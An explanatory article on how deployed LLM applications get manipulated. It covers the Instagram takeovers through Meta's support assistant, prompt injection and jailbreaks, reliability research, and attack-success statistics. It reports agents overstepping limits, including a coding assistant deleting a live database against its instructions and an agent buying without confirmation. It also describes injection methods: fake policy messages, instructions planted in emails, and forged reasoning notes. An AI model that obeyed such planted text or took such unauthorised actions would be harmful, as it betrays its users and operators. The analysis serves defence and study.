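# Manipulation of deployed LLM applications, and how unreliability invites it

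## How deployed applications work and who can manipulate them

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, how a given text continues. A deployed LLM application is a product in real use that an operator, usually a company, builds on such a model, such as a support agent on a retailer's site or an assistant that sorts a person's email. The operator adds instructions and data, and often lets the application take actions such as issuing a refund. Manipulation means using input to make the application do something its operator or user would not allow. These applications also go wrong when nobody attacks them, and people who study them disagree about how far manipulation results from that ordinary unreliability. The disagreement became public in the spring of 2026, over a series of account thefts on Instagram.

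### The Instagram account takeovers

In *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025), Meta announced the first test of an AI support assistant. The test ran on Facebook, and Meta intended the assistant to help with account recovery, among other tasks. In March 2026, Meta began a general release in both apps (Meta, 2026). The assistant could now reset passwords, update profile settings and report impersonators as well as answer questions. Meta limited these actions to Facebook at first, but it had also started offering the assistant to people who could not log in to Facebook or Instagram, beginning with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

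On June 1, the news site 404 Media reported in *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* that hackers were using the assistant to take over other people's accounts. According to press reports, the assistant linked the attackers' email addresses to those accounts, which let the attackers set new passwords. Accounts hijacked around that time included those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers had posted pro-Iranian images on the White House and Space Force accounts. Other attackers wanted money and took short usernames, which sell for high prices. The hackers estimated that the usernames they had taken could be resold for more than half a million dollars. Meta confirmed that someone had hacked the Obama White House account but disputed that hackers had used this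 method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* (2026).

The thefts had begun well before that weekend. *Data Breach Notices* (Office of the Maine Attorney General, 2026) dates the breach to April 17 and Meta's discovery of it to May 31, just over six weeks later. It lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine, without stating whether the total is worldwide. Quartz (2026) passed on a report that hackers were already discussing the flaw on Telegram in March, the month of the general release.

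A Meta spokesperson announced on June 1 that the company had resolved the issue. The next day more users reported losing their accounts, and members of the Telegram channels claimed that the method still worked, as The Next Web noted. Meta's fullest account is a June 5 letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, *Incident Notification* (2026). The company wrote that on May 31 it had disabled the tool and cancelled every outstanding reset link that the flaw had produced. It had also required a security check for the affected accounts. Meta said it would fix the faulty step before any relaunch and was reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms. Some of the losses reported on June 2 may have been older thefts that the owners noticed late, though that is a guess.

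Early reports conflicted on whether two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof such as a code from the owner's phone, had protected anyone. The Next Web wrote only that it may have blocked some takeovers. Engadget corrected its article, *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026), on June 10 to say that attackers had triggered password resets on accounts with the protection but had not got into them. Meta's letter resolves the conflict, as far as a primary source can, by stating that an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had left two-factor authentication off. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released a video of the method, and who had no reason to flatter Meta, had said the same.

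It is harder to settle which component failed. Meta wrote that "the tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate piece of code, which should have compared the email address in the request with the one on file. Because it did not, the system sent reset links to strangers' addresses. (The press reported that a new address was linked to the account, whereas Meta described a misdirected link, but the result for the owner was the same.) By Meta's account, nobody manipulated the model. The security writer Bruce Schneier drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Hacking Meta’s AI Chatbot* (2026). Schneier wrote that Meta had probably blocked this one tactic, but that many others exist and nobody can block them as a class, because LLM chatbots "are not trustworthy enough for this application". The programmer Simon Willison (2026) blamed the design, which let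 a support bot take a stranger through the whole recovery process in one go.

Meta is the only party that has seen the code, and it had a commercial reason to clear an assistant it was promoting. Still, its version is plausible. Nothing in a chat can prove who owns an account, but Meta can immediately check a database to see whether an address belongs to the account, and it promised to repair that check. The letter also concedes that, if the tool functioned as intended, Meta intended a system in which a single check protected a user's password from a stranger's request. A working check would answer much of Willison's complaint. It would not answer Schneier's, which is a claim about what the next attacker will find, and one incident cannot confirm that claim.

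### The parts of an application

The model itself only turns text into more text. Any other ability, such as reading a customer database or sending an email, comes from the software that the operator builds around it.

That software places a *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions, before the user's messages. In a recovery assistant, these might include a rule that only the owner may change an account's email address. The *conversation* comes next, made up of the user's messages and the replies so far. The software may also add *retrieved content*, such as help articles, web pages, incoming emails or a customer's record. Meta promises on its product page that help will be tailored to the user's account, device and recent activity, so the assistant must get that kind of information from somewhere.

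*Tools* are functions of ordinary software that the model can call. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the surrounding program reads it and carries it out. A function that sends a reset link is a tool. An application that acts through tools as well as writing text is an agent. *Permissions* determine what each tool may do and for whom. A reset tool might be allowed to send links to any address, or only to the address on file. The second restriction is a limit outside the model, which ordinary software enforces and no message to the model can override. By its own account, Meta had intended to have such a limit, but the limit had a bug.

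Before each reply, the software joins the system prompt, the conversation, the retrieved content and the results of earlier tool calls into one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Markers separate the parts, but the model receives them all through the same channel, and it has only a learned tendency to rank the operator's words above those of a web page. It can therefore confuse instructions with data. In *Understanding prompt injections*, OpenAI describes training its models to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones. It also lists monitoring, isolating risky actions and asking the user for confirmation as further layers of defense, which suggests that training alone is not enough.

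The output also depends partly on chance. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software draws one according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. A different draw near the beginning of the reply can turn a refusal into compliance. Always choosing the most likely token removes most of this variation, though rounding in the hardware's arithmetic can still change the choice when two tokens are almost equally likely. A user can also get a different reply by rephrasing the request, because the model then has a different sequence to continue.

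Suppose a shop's assistant grants an improper refund in 2 of every 100 conversations in which someone asks for one. An operator who tries the request once will very probably see a refusal and may conclude that the rule holds. A customer who tries it in 50 separate conversations has about a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of getting the refund at least once, if the attempts are independent. The *attack success rate* is therefore 2 percent per attempt and about 64 percent per customer who makes 50 attempts, so a published figure means little unless the reader knows which rate it is. Neither rate can be calculated for the Instagram thefts, because the Maine listing gives the number of people affected but Meta's letter does not give the number of attempts.

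### Who manipulates, and what the attacks are called

The Instagram thieves were users seeking a gain, and so is a customer who wants a refund that the shop's rules exclude. Such people control little beyond the conversation, and may need no technique beyond a plain request. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher interviewed by Krebs on Security, compared the assistant to human support staff, whom callers have long deceived into opening other people's accounts. The Next Web argued that a human agent would have verified the caller's identity. This overrates human agents, since the same article lists bribing telephone company staff among the older ways of stealing usernames. Still, a person told to check identity usually will, and can become suspicious after repeated odd requests. A software flaw, however, stays open to everyone who hears of it until someone repairs it.

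Other users want content that the developer trained the model to withhold. For example, someone asks a homework assistant how to make a dangerous drug, gets a refusal, and reworks the request until the model gives the recipe. Input that achieves this is called a *jailbreak*. It works against the model's safety training, which is much the same in every product built on that model, whereas the refund-seeker works against a rule that one operator wrote for one shop. A successful jailbreak doesn't change any customer's record, and any harm falls on people outside the conversation.

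*Prompt injection* is an attack in which the model follows the attacker's text as an instruction, against the wishes of the operator or the user. The attacker may be the user, such as a customer who gets a staff discount from a shop's assistant by typing a message disguised as a new policy from management. In *indirect prompt injection*, someone else plants the text in content that the application will later read. For example, a user might ask an email agent to summarise the morning's messages, one of which is from a stranger and contains an instruction to send them a bank statement. The agent forwards the statement as well as writing the summary, and the user may never see the planted text.

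OpenAI reserves the term prompt injection for this last kind, in which a third party misleads the model, and compares it to phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into giving away passwords. It advises users to give an agent one specific task, because hidden text can more easily mislead an agent told to go through an inbox and do whatever is necessary. It also advises limiting an agent's logged-in access, because an agent that is not logged in to an account has less to give away.

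The same wording can serve as a jailbreak or a prompt injection, depending on whose rule the attacker breaks and where the text enters the system. The Instagram case is hard to classify by that standard. Willison thought it hardly qualified as prompt injection, since the attackers simply asked and disguised nothing as an instruction. The security company Malwarebytes, in *Meta’s AI support bot happily handed Instagram accounts to hackers* (2026), preferred the 1980s term "confused deputy", which means a program that uses its own powers on behalf of someone who lacks them. The older term is useful because it applies whether the mistake was in the model or in the code behind it.

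### Reliability, security and vulnerability

For these applications, reliability means doing the intended job consistently under stated conditions, with ordinary variation in the input and accidental faults in the surroundings. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four parts, taken from aviation, nuclear power and similar industries. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a survey that adopts the same four, consistency is whether the same task, run several times, ends the same way by a similar route. Robustness is how the system behaves when the wording changes or a tool fails. Predictability is whether the system is right when it is confident. Safety is how probable a violation is and how severe its consequences would be.

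Rabanser and colleagues give each part a score. For consistency of outcome, they run every task several times, take the share of successes *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)² and average over the tasks. A task that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores zero. A task that fails every time scores a perfect 1, since its outcome never varies. They designed the measure this way to keep consistency separate from accuracy. But consistency alone offers little protection, because a recovery tool that sends a reset link to every stranger who asks is also consistent.

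Rabanser and colleagues define an agent's safety score as 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity, where the gravest violations have a severity of 1. An agent that does something disastrous in one task out of a hundred and behaves well in the rest would score 0.99. They keep this score out of their overall average because averaging hides rare disasters. The score is even less informative when someone is attacking the agent. Ordinary users encounter the bad task at random, but an attacker who has identified it can request it repeatedly, so the 1 percent rate no longer predicts how often the agent will fail.

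A system is secure if it keeps doing its intended job when someone is deliberately trying to make it fail. Rabanser and colleagues test for natural variation and incidental faults, but not for attacks. Yet when they review earlier research, they place prompt injection under robustness, as one more condition that a system should withstand. The boundary between security and robustness therefore seems unclear even within their paper.

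*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) set out to give specialists in reliability and security a common vocabulary. It defines a *failure* as an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of the error. Faults may be internal or external to the system. A *vulnerability* is an internal fault that enables an external fault to harm the system, and an external fault cannot cause an error without one.

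Meta's account of the thefts fits this chain closely. The internal fault was that the system did not compare the address supplied with the one on file, and this fault stayed dormant until someone supplied a different address. The attacker's request was the external fault. The error was a reset link addressed to the wrong mailbox, and the failure occurred when the system sent it. The failure did not lead to a takeover of accounts whose owners had turned on two-factor authentication.

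The same internal fault could also have taken effect without an attacker. An owner who mistyped an address could have accidentally sent the link to a stranger, which is a reliability problem by any definition. An owner who had lost the old mailbox could have typed a new address, got straight back into the account and been pleased with the result. In its letter, Meta calls its figure of 37 affected users in Nebraska an upper bound, because some of those who got in may have been the rightful owners. A trial with honest customers might well have counted such recoveries as good service and missed the flaw.

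Avižienis and colleagues define reliability as continuity of correct service. They define security as the combination of availability for authorised actions only, confidentiality, and the absence of unauthorised alterations, so it depends on what each user is authorised to do. They count intruders among the things a system must cope with, and define them as malicious entities that try to exceed whatever authority they have. An intruder can therefore be a customer with a valid account as well as an outside hacker. They also require a specification to state how often and how severely a system may fail *for specified classes of faults*. An operator who has considered only accidents therefore has an incomplete specification, even if the application performs well. These definitions don't settle whether the internal faults that attackers use in LLM applications are mostly the same ones that cause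 failures for honest users.

### Three views of the problem

One view is that attackers mostly find and repeat ordinary errors that the application would make without them, so the main remedy is to make it more reliable. A second view is that manipulation is a separate security flaw, which would remain even if the application never failed an honest user. A third is that some manipulation will succeed whatever its cause, so operators should contain the risk by limiting what the application can do.

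## The view that manipulation exploits ordinary unreliability

If manipulation mostly exploits ordinary errors, an attacker can find a request that the application already handles wrongly and send it on purpose, without needing a special kind of input.

### Using the mistakes a system already makes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, made this argument about image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to a category. Researchers had by then published dozens of defenses against "adversarial examples", by which most of them meant pictures that a classifier gets right until an attacker changes them slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would be limited to small changes like these, and found none. Spammers make their pictures from scratch,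 and someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over.

They proposed a cruder attack as a check on any defense. In the "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Every defense they surveyed was vulnerable to it, because every defended classifier still misclassified some ordinary test pictures. Several defenses had even raised that error rate, which made the classifier more vulnerable to this attack than it would have been with no defense.

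Gilmer and colleagues illustrated this with Not Hotdog, a phone app that judges whether a photo contains a hot dog. People who presumably knew nothing about machine learning fooled it with photos of things like a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot dog costume, and posted the results on Twitter. A more troubling example was a classifier of handwritten digits. Its developers had hardened it against small changes, and other researchers had failed to defeat it using only such changes. Gilmer and colleagues instead drew a line at a random angle across the digits. They needed a median of six tries to produce an error, and no access to the model's internals.

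This argument carries over easily to deployed LLM applications, because a customer who wants an improper refund writes the whole message and has no reason to keep it close to a harmless original message.

Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagreed with part of it in a separate subsection, arguing that the volume of errors rarely matters. For security, he argued, it matters more whether an attacker can find the errors easily, whether many models share them and whether they recur every time. That seems right, and the main argument still holds. The attacker still exploits errors that the system makes anyway, but the average error rate is a poor guide to how exposed the system is. Gilmer and colleagues describe an artificial dataset on which an attacker could reliably find errors in a classifier that failed on fewer than one input in a hundred million.

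### Errors in random noise

Ordinary errors may also explain the attacks that do rely on tiny changes. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) starts from the fact that classifiers also fail on pictures with random noise, even though nobody chose the noise to cause harm.

A picture of *n* colour values is a point in *n*-dimensional space. Gaussian noise of scale *s* adds to each value an independent random amount drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation *s*. Suppose the classifier gets a fraction *m* of the noisy copies of a picture wrong, where *m* is less than one half. Let Φ(*t*) be the probability that a draw from the standard bell curve falls below *t*. Then the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is at most −*s*Φ⁻¹(*m*). If *m* is 1 percent, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so at least half of the noisy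 copies lie within 2.33*s* of a picture the classifier gets wrong.

The theorem holds for any classifier because it rests on a fact about bell curves called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. Among all regions that contain a given share of the noisy copies, a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, is the farthest from a typical noisy copy, so errors that form any other shape are at least as close. At a given noise level, a developer can therefore increase the bound only by making the classifier err less often.

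The distance to the nearest error is small compared with the noise. Ford and colleagues use *s* = 0.1 and small colour pictures from a standard dataset, each with 3,072 values. A typical noisy copy lies about 5.54 from the original (0.1 × √3072), whereas 2.33*s* is only 0.23. A classifier that fails on 1% of these noisy copies therefore has errors more than twenty times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy is.

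The bound applies to the typical *noisy* picture, but an attacker usually starts from a clean one. If the model is linear, its boundary is flat, and the nearest error to a clean picture is exactly 2.33*s* away. Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues searched several of them for the nearest error to each test picture. Most of the distances were close to the linear prediction. They concluded that the error rate in noise is enough to explain adversarial examples, without assuming anything strange about these networks.

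Their training experiments mostly support this view. Training on attacked pictures also reduced errors on noisy ones, and training on noisy pictures gave some protection against attacks. Several published defenses that other researchers had already broken did not reduce errors on noisy pictures. But the hardened digit classifier resisted small changes without doing better in noise, and training on attacked pictures cut accuracy on pictures with severely altered contrast from about 85 percent to 55 percent. So even an image classifier can become more reliable in one respect and less reliable in another.

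Little of the mathematics applies to text. Words are discrete and any measure of distance between two messages is a matter of choice, so a sentence has no counterpart to adding 0.1 to every colour value. The inequality doesn't apply either, because typing errors and paraphrases don't follow a bell curve. Ford and colleagues also assume that noise leaves the correct answer unchanged, whereas deleting the word "not" from a customer's message can reverse it. The figure of 2.33*s* is therefore of no use to the operator of a support agent. The work is still a precedent, because it found that an apparent security flaw was largely a consequence of the ordinary error rate.

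Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, proves a bound for language models that runs in the opposite direction. The paper defines robustness as the average probability that a decision, such as a verdict on an answer, stays the same after a small change to the input. Vulnerability to attacks that make only small changes is at most one minus robustness, so a system that keeps its decision 95 percent of the time would be at most 5 percent vulnerable. This supports the hope of gaining security through reliability, but the bound covers only deterministic decisions and small changes. For all other attacks, such as planting a paragraph of new instructions, Maloyan offers a model fitted to data, without a proof.

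### What repeated attempts add up to

Unlike most image classifiers, an LLM application can give different answers to the same question, so an attacker can repeat a failed attempt and succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance reaches 50 percent after about 0.69/*p* attempts, which is 35 attempts when *p* is 2 percent and 347 when it is 0.2 percent. An operator who makes an error ten times rarer therefore forces the attacker to make about ten times as many attempts, which is a real obstacle for a customer typing by hand but a small one for an attacker using a script.

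Anthropic has published figures that allow a test of the formula. The *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 describes an attack on the model as a coding agent. Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan, planted instructions in material that the agent would read, making 200 attempts in each of 40 scenarios. When the model reasoned in writing before acting and had no additional safeguards, 0.56 percent of attempts succeeded, or about 45 out of 8,000.

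If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a scenario would have been 1 − 0.9944²⁰⁰, or about 67 percent. Attacks would then have succeeded in about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but they succeeded in only 13. The same calculation also overestimates the number of compromised scenarios in the two other settings Anthropic tested, in which the model operated a computer's graphical interface or used a browser.

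| Setting (Opus 5, with written reasoning, no additional safeguards) | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts | Scenarios expected to fall | Scenarios that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 |
| Computer use | 200 | 0.54% | 9 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | 10 | 3.70% | 41 of 129 | 11 of 129 |

This is because successes cluster in weak scenarios. If every attempt succeeds in one scenario and none succeeds in another, the average success rate is 50 percent. Ten independent attempts at that rate would almost certainly produce a success in both scenarios, but only one ever has any. Repeated successes in the same scenario raise the average rate without adding to the number of scenarios in which an attempt has succeeded. Whenever scenarios differ in strength, applying the formula to their average therefore overstates that number. The effect is even clearer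 for the predecessor model, Claude Opus 4.8. With written reasoning, 7.03 percent of the coding attempts against it succeeded. If the odds had been equal across scenarios, that rate would have produced a success in all 40, but 17 had none in 200 attempts each.

However, the average rate understates the danger in weak scenarios. All of the roughly 15 successes in computer use came from one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5 percent. At that rate, twenty attempts have a 79 percent chance of at least one success, compared with 10 percent at the average rate. Shade had to spread its attempts evenly across the scenarios, but an attacker who has found the weak one can keep targeting it. The 200 failures in each of the other scenarios don't prove them safe either, because a true success rate of up to about 1.5 percent is compatible with that result at the 95 percent confidence level.

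Shade had advantages that a real attacker may lack. It had trained on these same scenarios, though in the coding test that training was against earlier models. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Both points apply less to a shop's public assistant, which a customer can study at leisure by using it. Shade's attempts were probably not independent, since Shade refines what has worked. The published totals do not separate that effect from differences between scenarios.

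Clustering would appear if attackers exploit the places where an agent is already unreliable, but also if some scenarios offer a better place to plant an instruction. Distinguishing these explanations would require knowing how often the agent failed in each scenario when nobody attacked it, and Anthropic's table lists only attacks.

### Clusters of ordinary errors

Honest questions produce the same pattern. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. From these answers, the researchers estimated how often a model would make no mistakes in sixteen tries at a family, four at each variant.

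The five best models were right on 96 to 98 percent of single tries, but on average they got all sixteen tries right for only 85.8 percent of families. The drop would have been much larger if errors had fallen at random. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model in the test, was right on 97.8 percent of single tries. If its tries had been independent, it would have gotten all sixteen right for about 70 percent of families (0.978¹⁶), but it did so for 92.4 percent. Its mistakes were concentrated in a few questions, much as the successful attacks on Opus 5 were in a few scenarios.

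Across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right. An attacker can exploit an intermittent error by repeating the request. A consistent error takes effort to find, but then works every time for anyone who knows about it, as when a coding tool keeps recommending the same nonexistent software package and an attacker registers the name. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were consistent. It got 97.9 percent of questions right at least once in four tries and 97.5 percent right all four times, so a fifth try would seldom have changed the result. The repeated-attempt formula therefore barely applies to this model on these questions.

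Several models also shared many of the errors. In one family of questions about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models gave wrong answers to the same variant. That variant accounted for 78 wrong answers in 108 tries, against 11 for the other three variants together. Such errors are repeatable and shared, two of the properties that Goodfellow thought made an error useful to an attacker. Shared errors also limit what an operator gains by having a second model check the first. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* cites experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their failure rates is not valid. If each model missed 1 percent of bad requests, both would miss only one in ten thousand if their failures were independent.

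Goodfellow's other property, that errors are easy to find, is less certain. Kelly and colleagues found that failure on one variant only weakly predicted failure on the other variants in the same family. Among the twelve best models, most families with any error had exactly one variant that caused errors, and the model solved the other three every time. An attacker therefore can't easily guess where the next error is, but an operator who has seen a model refuse three wordings of a forbidden request has also learned little about how it will respond to a fourth.

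Errors of visual perception, such as miscounting coffee mugs, made up 73 percent of the wrong answers, and an attacker would probably find them hard to exploit. The 8 percent in which the model accepted a false premise, or solved the familiar version of a puzzle without noticing that a detail had changed, look more useful. Someone who cites a refund policy that the shop never had, for example, is relying on the model to accept a false premise. The percentages are a poor guide to everyday requests, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed during development. They also gave the models no system prompt and no tools.

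The view fits badly with the finding that human raters answered 90.8 percent of the original questions correctly, which means the best models now make fewer mistakes on such questions than people do. If the error rate alone decided how easy a system is to manipulate, those models should already be harder to deceive than a human clerk, and few operators would accept that. A defender of the view can reasonably reply that clerks do not all make the same mistake at once, whereas every customer of an application uses the same model. But that reply depends on the model's errors being uniform, not on how often they occur.

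### How far rarity protects

If developers make the remaining errors rarer, an attacker who only repeats a request will succeed proportionally less often. The success rate of an attacker who can also choose the wording may fall much less.

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a result of this kind under explicit assumptions. They score each sentence for a given behaviour, such as politeness, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one well behaved and one badly behaved. The badly behaved source has a weight α, its share of the output before anyone has typed anything. Training can make α tiny, but the theorem requires it to be greater than zero. The badly behaved source must also score below some negative level γ whatever text comes before it, and its text must differ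 statistically from the other source's by more than a fixed average amount β per sentence.

Under these conditions, for any chosen margin ε, some input brings the whole model's average score to within ε of γ, or below it. That input needs at most (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) sentences. Because this bound depends on α only through its logarithm, making the bad behaviour a thousand times rarer through training adds only 6.9/β sentences to it, whereas an attacker who only repeats a request would need about a thousand times as many attempts. Wolf and colleagues estimate β at between 5 and 20 for the Llama family of models, so the addition is about 0.3 to 1.4 sentences.

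In this framework, a protective system prompt only lengthens the input an attacker needs, roughly in proportion to the prompt's own length. In an experiment on Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, the default protective prompt delayed the change in behaviour by about one sentence. Conversation helps the defender a little more, because each well-behaved reply becomes part of the text the model continues, and the attacker has to outweigh it. Generating several replies and keeping the best one lengthens the required input only by a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of replies.

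The result depends heavily on its assumptions. Nobody can separate a real model into a well-behaved and a badly behaved source, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 to behave badly and used it as a stand-in for the second. They tested traits of text, such as agreeableness and disagreeableness, and it is a guess that the same mathematics governs an agent's decision to issue a refund. The theorem guarantees that a successful input exists only if the attacker can write enough text, so an operator could in principle escape it with a strict limit on message length. It also does not apply to a behaviour that training has removed completely. But no amount of testing can distinguish an α of zero from a very small one, and Wolf and colleagues estimated α for Llama at between about one in 66 million and one in ten trillion.

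The result supports the diagnosis that attackers amplify what a model already does on rare occasions. It gives much less support to reducing the error rate as a remedy, since in this framework each further reduction adds almost no protection. The remedy may even help attackers. Wolf and colleagues found β to be about five times as large in the chat version of Llama 2, which developers had trained on human ratings, as in the version without that training. A larger β means that a shorter input is enough. They conjecture that such training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out.

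### Agents at work for honest users

Writing a rude sentence is very different from paying an improper refund. The closest evidence on agents that handle money and bookings comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, in which the agent talks to customers and changes bookings or pays refunds. GAIA has 165 research and office tasks that require web browsing and work with files. Each agent did every task five times, and then again with reworded instructions, with faulty tools and with renamed data fields.

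Accuracy rose considerably over those two years, but overall reliability improved only slightly. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench, which simulates customer service, and barely visible on GAIA. The researchers suggest that τ-bench's more structured tasks make reliable behaviour easier, although they do not rule out other causes. If attackers exploit unreliability, then by this measure two years of rapid progress have done little to reduce their opportunities.

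Consistency of outcome was low in every model, even though the researchers had switched off random sampling wherever a model allowed it. Applications with the usual settings may therefore vary more. Larger models were often no more consistent than small ones, and sometimes less so. The score also penalizes rare failures less than an operator might like. If the shop's assistant wrongly granted 2 refund requests in 100, it would score (2 × 0.98 − 1)², or 0.92 out of 1, but a customer who asked 50 times would probably get a refund.

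The agents coped well with failing tools and renamed fields, but many did noticeably worse when the researchers rephrased an instruction, although the newest models improved modestly. Rephrasing is the only one of these disturbances that any member of the public can easily cause. The robustness score hides some of the effect because it divides average accuracy on the rephrased tasks by average accuracy on the originals. An agent that fails one task after rewording and newly succeeds at another therefore gets a full score, even though an attacker needs only the one failure.

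Predictability matters to an operator who wants to pass doubtful cases to a person. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was. Recent models were better at calibration, which means that tasks completed with 80 percent confidence succeed about 80 percent of the time. They were not consistently better at discrimination, which means having higher confidence in their successes than in their failures. Discrimination generally improved in customer service but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than older ones. Where discrimination is poor, a review of low-confidence cases will miss many errors, including any that a customer has deliberately caused.

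The safety results are the most relevant to theft. On τ-bench, the researchers checked whether agents made unauthorised changes, charged or refunded the wrong amount, skipped identity checks or let a customer get round a policy. The newest models broke these rules much less often than older ones, and most violations were of low or moderate severity. Wrong amounts were the most common violation in every model. Another language model did the judging, which adds errors of its own. When an agent gives a customer too much money by accident, that customer has made the sort of request a dishonest customer is looking for.

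Rabanser and colleagues also list real-world failures that involved no attacker. A coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without getting the required confirmation. An attacker might want to cause either harm. Since both happened by accident, it is plausible that attacks and accidents often stem from the same weakness, but this isn't proof, because different weaknesses can lead to the same harm.

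The study could not settle this because it excluded attacks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* sets a stricter standard, under which any claim of reliability must specify the operating conditions, including expected adversarial ones. By that standard, the scores of Rabanser and colleagues hold for honest customers but do not measure reliability in an application open to everyone. Testing whether attackers succeed on the tasks where an agent is already inconsistent would require giving the same agent the same tasks with honest users and with attackers, then comparing the failures task by task.

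## The view that manipulation is a security flaw that reliability does not remove

People who regard manipulation as a separate security flaw argue that trials with honest users, though useful, don't measure exposure to attack, because an attacker can send inputs that no honest user would.

### Chance faults and chosen faults

This argument is older than language models. In the 1995 paper *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham asked why engineers kept getting cryptographic protocols wrong. These protocols are short exchanges of coded messages that let computers confirm whom they are dealing with. A protocol may have only two to five messages, yet researchers regularly found errors in well-known ones years after publication. One error, in a protocol Needham had helped design, went unnoticed for seventeen years.

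Anderson and Needham blamed an opponent who can alter messages at will. Engineers normally plan for accidents, as if programming "Murphy's computer", where anything that can go wrong will. A network under an opponent's control is "Satan's computer", whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, used the same two images to distinguish reliability from security. On Satan's computer, a fault that would occur by chance once in a billion transactions matters as soon as a criminal can cause it on purpose.

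Anderson and Needham gave an example from one of Britain's largest banks, which wanted its cash machines to keep working while its central computers were busy overnight. The bank stored each customer's PIN in encrypted form on the card's magnetic strip and gave the machines the key so they could check the PIN themselves. But nothing tied the PIN to the account number on the same strip. A criminal with card-encoding equipment put someone else's account number on his own card and withdrew the victim's money with his own PIN. He taught other criminals to do the same, which led to at least two trials, and the bad publicity forced the bank to process all withdrawals online.

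The machines had not malfunctioned. They made the same check every time, and it gave the right result for honest customers, who do not rewrite their cards. They would have scored a perfect 1 on Rabanser and colleagues' consistency measure. That consistency also helped the criminals, because a trick that worked once would work again for anyone who learned it. Fixing jammed card readers would have made the machines more reliable without making the fraud any harder. Unlike the flaw in Meta's account recovery, which honest owners could have found by accident, this one would not have shown up in honest use.

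Anderson and Needham also reported evidence that seems to favour the opposing view. Surveys of banking systems and utility meters had found that most real security failures came from people opportunistically exploiting design and management blunders, and few from clever attacks on the encryption. But honest users may never encounter such a blunder. The designers of one prepaid electricity meter protected the amount of credit on a token but forgot to protect the tariff. A forged token with a tariff of a fraction of a cent per kilowatt hour kept the meter running almost for ever, while customers who bought tokens in a shop had no reason to notice the flaw.

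### Instructions and data in one channel

Prompt injection is a good candidate for a flaw of this kind. Willison named it on September 12, 2022, a day after Riley Goodside posted examples online. Goodside had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a text that contained an instruction, and the model carried out the instruction instead of translating it, even when the request warned that the text might contain such a trick. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out that developers were building products the same way, by joining their own instructions and a stranger's text into one string. Three days later a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to posts about remote work, and users soon got it to threaten the president.

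For example, when a user asks an email agent for a summary of the morning's messages, the model continues a single sequence containing both the request and the emails. In its training data, a request is often followed by an attempt to fulfil it. A request inside an email therefore makes the model more likely to write text that fulfils it, and in an agent that text may be a tool call. Training the model to rank the user above an email makes this less likely but does not rule it out. If the model writes the call, the surrounding program carries it out, because a call prompted by a stranger looks the same as one the user wanted.

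In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) investigated why the labels that separate the parts of the sequence fail to prevent the attack. They built probes that read a model's internal activity to show which role, such as user or tool, the model assigns to a stretch of text. The models judged the source of a text by how it sounded rather than by its label, and text that imitated a trusted role looked the same internally as text that had that role. In one test, they planted fabricated reasoning written like the notes a model makes for itself before it answers. Leading models treated these notes as their own reasoning, and the attack succeeded 60 percent of the time with the forged notes and almost never without them.

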